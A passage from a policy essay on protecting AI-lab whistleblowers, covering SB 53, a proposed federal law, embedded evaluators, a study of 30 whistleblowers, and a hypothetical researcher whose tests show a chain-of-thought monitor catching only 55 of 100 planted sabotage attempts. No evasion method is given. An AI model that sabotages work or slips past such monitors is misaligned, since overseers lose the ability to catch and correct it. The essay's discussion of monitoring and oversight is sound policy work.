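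These protections matter more now that the EU can enforce its rules for the most capable models. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, includes protections for whistleblowers. American staff can also send reports to Europe, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggested that some might prefer this if no American office had the expertise to understand their reports. But an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use European law against a Californian employer that fired her.

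The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader than SB 53 in one important way, because it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would protect an employee who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that government employees have had this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

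In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections that also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). There is no sign that the whistleblower protections have since become law. If they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

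### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with nearly the same access to a company as an employee. Amodei promised such access in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, and Altman matched the promise the same day, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House committing participating companies to use external auditors. The accord can't be enforced in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding", as Koch (2026) recalled in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

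OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators and METR's investigation at Anthropic, both described earlier, give outsiders a good deal of access. The agreements also leave OpenAI some control over what the evaluators publish and when.

These arrangements help with an old difficulty in whistleblowing, that insiders can't safely share evidence outsiders can't see. An evaluator who already has the company's test results may notice a problem without anyone having to report it and risk punishment.

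But an embedded evaluator has much less power than a government inspector. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine the bank and restrict its business, while a lab can release a model even after an evaluator publishes a critical report. Evaluators also depend on the lab for access, so they may hesitate to refuse a request for a delay or to challenge a redaction. In September, California created a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and another for registering auditors, as Lau and colleagues reported. That might make their qualifications easier to judge, but it doesn't by itself give them power over a release.

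### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

AI whistleblowers are too few and too recent to study statistically, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at other fields. Beri and Baker randomly chose 30 cases since 1970 from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to record details such as the whistleblower's motives and what happened afterwards, and gave a range for details where the sources were unclear.

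At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87 percent seemed to have moral motives, often alongside others. Half first reported the problem inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it outside. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, including 20 to 30 percent who lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of roughly half and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

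Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 percent of them before they spoke. Almost as many, at least 40 percent, doubted that anyone would act on their report. In terms of the earlier model, they worried about a low *p* about as often as a high *q*. A lab that protected people perfectly from retaliation but rarely changed a decision would therefore address only half of the problem.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, along with legal protection, financial rewards and advice for people deciding whether to come forward. People who stay anonymous rarely appear on lists of famous whistleblowers, so Beri and Baker's argument for anonymity rests more on reasoning than on these four cases.

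The same bias affects other figures. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so the true rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers may be lower. All 30 also got their information out, so the study can't show what distinguishes them from people who gave up or kept quiet. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, 17 retaliation cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent.

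### Following one concern under pressure

Suppose a safety researcher at a California lab tests the system that monitors a new model's chain of thought. She plants 100 attempts at sabotage, and the monitor catches 55. It caught 90 with the previous model, which did more of its reasoning in words. The company plans to release the new model in three weeks. A rival is suing the company, the state's attorney general is investigating it, and its security team is looking for whoever has been talking to a reporter.

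She starts with her manager, as most people would. The release team might reply that other safeguards will catch most of the 45 attempts the monitor misses. If someone has tested those safeguards, her objection may deserve to be rejected. If nobody has, it could still go no further than her manager, who has no authority to order a test that would delay the release. The company's lawyers, who don't decide when to release models, may also ask her to send any further messages on the subject to them, hoping to keep the messages out of court.

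Next she tries the internal reporting line. At OpenAI, the line would help a good deal if the executives who approved the release had seen only the old figure of 90, since the reviewers check for missing information. If the executives knew about the new figure of 55 and accepted it, Compliance could properly close the case. At Anthropic, she could use the anonymous line if the safety policy promised effective monitoring, but otherwise she would have to use the general forum. At Google DeepMind, she could go to a board member, but the first promised update might arrive nine days after the release. At xAI, the policy it described in 2025 covered only violations of law, so she would need good reason to believe that the weaker monitoring broke the law.

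Anonymity gives limited protection to an employee who reports a safety concern. OpenAI promises that it can't identify users of its hotline from technical data. But if only five people have seen the test results she is reporting, and she complained about them in a meeting last week, the company doesn't need that data to identify her. A search for a leaker makes this worse, because OpenAI's Compliance team handles reports of leaks as well as safety reports. Nothing suggests that the team misuses safety reports to find leakers, but employees have to trust it not to.

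She could use the anonymous process that SB 53 requires, and her report would reach the board, but boards need to hear about such reports only once a quarter. If she reports at a random point in the quarter, the chance that the next update comes before the release is about 23 percent (21 days out of 91).

The attorney general is a better prospect than usual because the office is already investigating. California protects employees who give information about suspected violations to a public body conducting an inquiry, so although the investigation makes her managers nervous, it also gives her someone to talk to. Her best argument would be that the company has broken its published framework or misled the public about its monitoring. If the framework promises only to "consider" monitoring, she would have little to report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray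 and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions.

Without a violation, SB 53 would protect her report only if she is a covered employee and has reason to believe that the weaker monitor creates a danger on the enormous scale the law requires. Even if the attorney general agrees with her, the office has no clear power to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The federal proposal would make her report easier to protect but would not give anyone a new power to stop the release.

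Employers may argue that a safety researcher who reports a failed test is only doing her job, and so isn't a whistleblower. If that argument succeeds, the people most likely to find a problem could have the weakest claim to protection when they report it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that laws explicitly protect reports made as part of someone's job. California already protects such reports when they concern legal violations, but it is less clear that it protects them when the danger breaks no law.

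She could also report to a European authority if the weaker monitoring breaches the AI Act. The authority would have to understand the evidence and act within three weeks, which is unlikely for any regulator.

The embedded evaluators may be the quickest way to get an outside expert opinion. If METR's staff can already see the results, she only has to make sure they know where to look. If the monitor is outside their agreed scope, she would take a serious risk by sending the results herself. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to evaluators, and one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been its contact for METR. Even if the evaluators agree with her, a redaction could hide why the monitor got worse, and a delay could push their report past the release date.

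She could also go to a journalist. That might well stop the release, because managers facing a lawsuit and an investigation would not want newspapers to report the figure of 55 just before the release. But she would probably lose her job, and she might have little defense under American law. The fourth request of the Right to Warn letter was meant for someone in her position, who has tried every other route and found each too slow.

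None of the official routes delays the release while someone considers her objection. An unresolved concern could keep a reactor shut at Millstone or a shuttle on the ground at NASA. A lab could adopt a modest version of this by giving a senior safety officer the power to postpone a release for, say, ten working days while people outside the release team examine a written objection. Some objections would be wrong, and each of those could delay a release by up to two weeks. The officer could limit these delays by rejecting objections that repeat settled arguments. But few labs seem to have anyone suited to the job. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

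### Telling a safety report from a leak

The company in this example has good reasons to worry about leaks. Its model's design may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor who learned it could catch up without paying for that work. A detailed account of how to fool the monitor would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. The Right to Warn letter accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

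Since 2016, an exception in American trade secret law has allowed people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whistleblowing can correct for the excessive secrecy that property rights give companies over their algorithms. But the 2016 exception covers only suspected violations, so, like older whistleblower laws, it doesn't protect people who report dangers that are legal.

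A company could fill much of that gap with a rule based on what the information is and who receives it, regardless of the employee's opinion of the company.

| Information | Government authority | Embedded evaluator | Other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety results and the decisions based on them** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after a quick review |
| **Design details that explain a result** | Allowed in confidence, if needed to show the danger | Allowed if the evaluator has clearance | Forbidden |
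| **Model weights, passwords and working attacks** | Only through a secure process | Only through a secure process | Forbidden |

Under this rule, the researcher could tell METR that the monitor's score had fallen from 90 to 55, even if METR's agreement didn't mention the monitor, but she could not send the model's design to a friend at another lab and call it a safety disclosure. Someone outside the release team should do the quick review of disclosures to other outsiders. That reviewer should have to name the secret that a refusal protects, since the company could otherwise treat information as confidential just because it is embarrassing.

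Cases are hardest when the result itself reveals the secret. If the monitor's score falls sharply because the model reasons in a new way, a competitor might guess the design from the score alone. The company could reasonably withhold the score from the public for a time, provided it shows both the score and the design to the evaluators and the relevant authority. Someone qualified could still check the researcher's concern, and the company would not have to trust her to decide what its competitors learn.

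Such a rule would also make punishment easier to judge. A company that fired someone for a leak could say what kind of information the employee leaked, and to what kind of recipient, without revealing the information itself. Colleagues could then tell whether their own conversations with evaluators were still safe.
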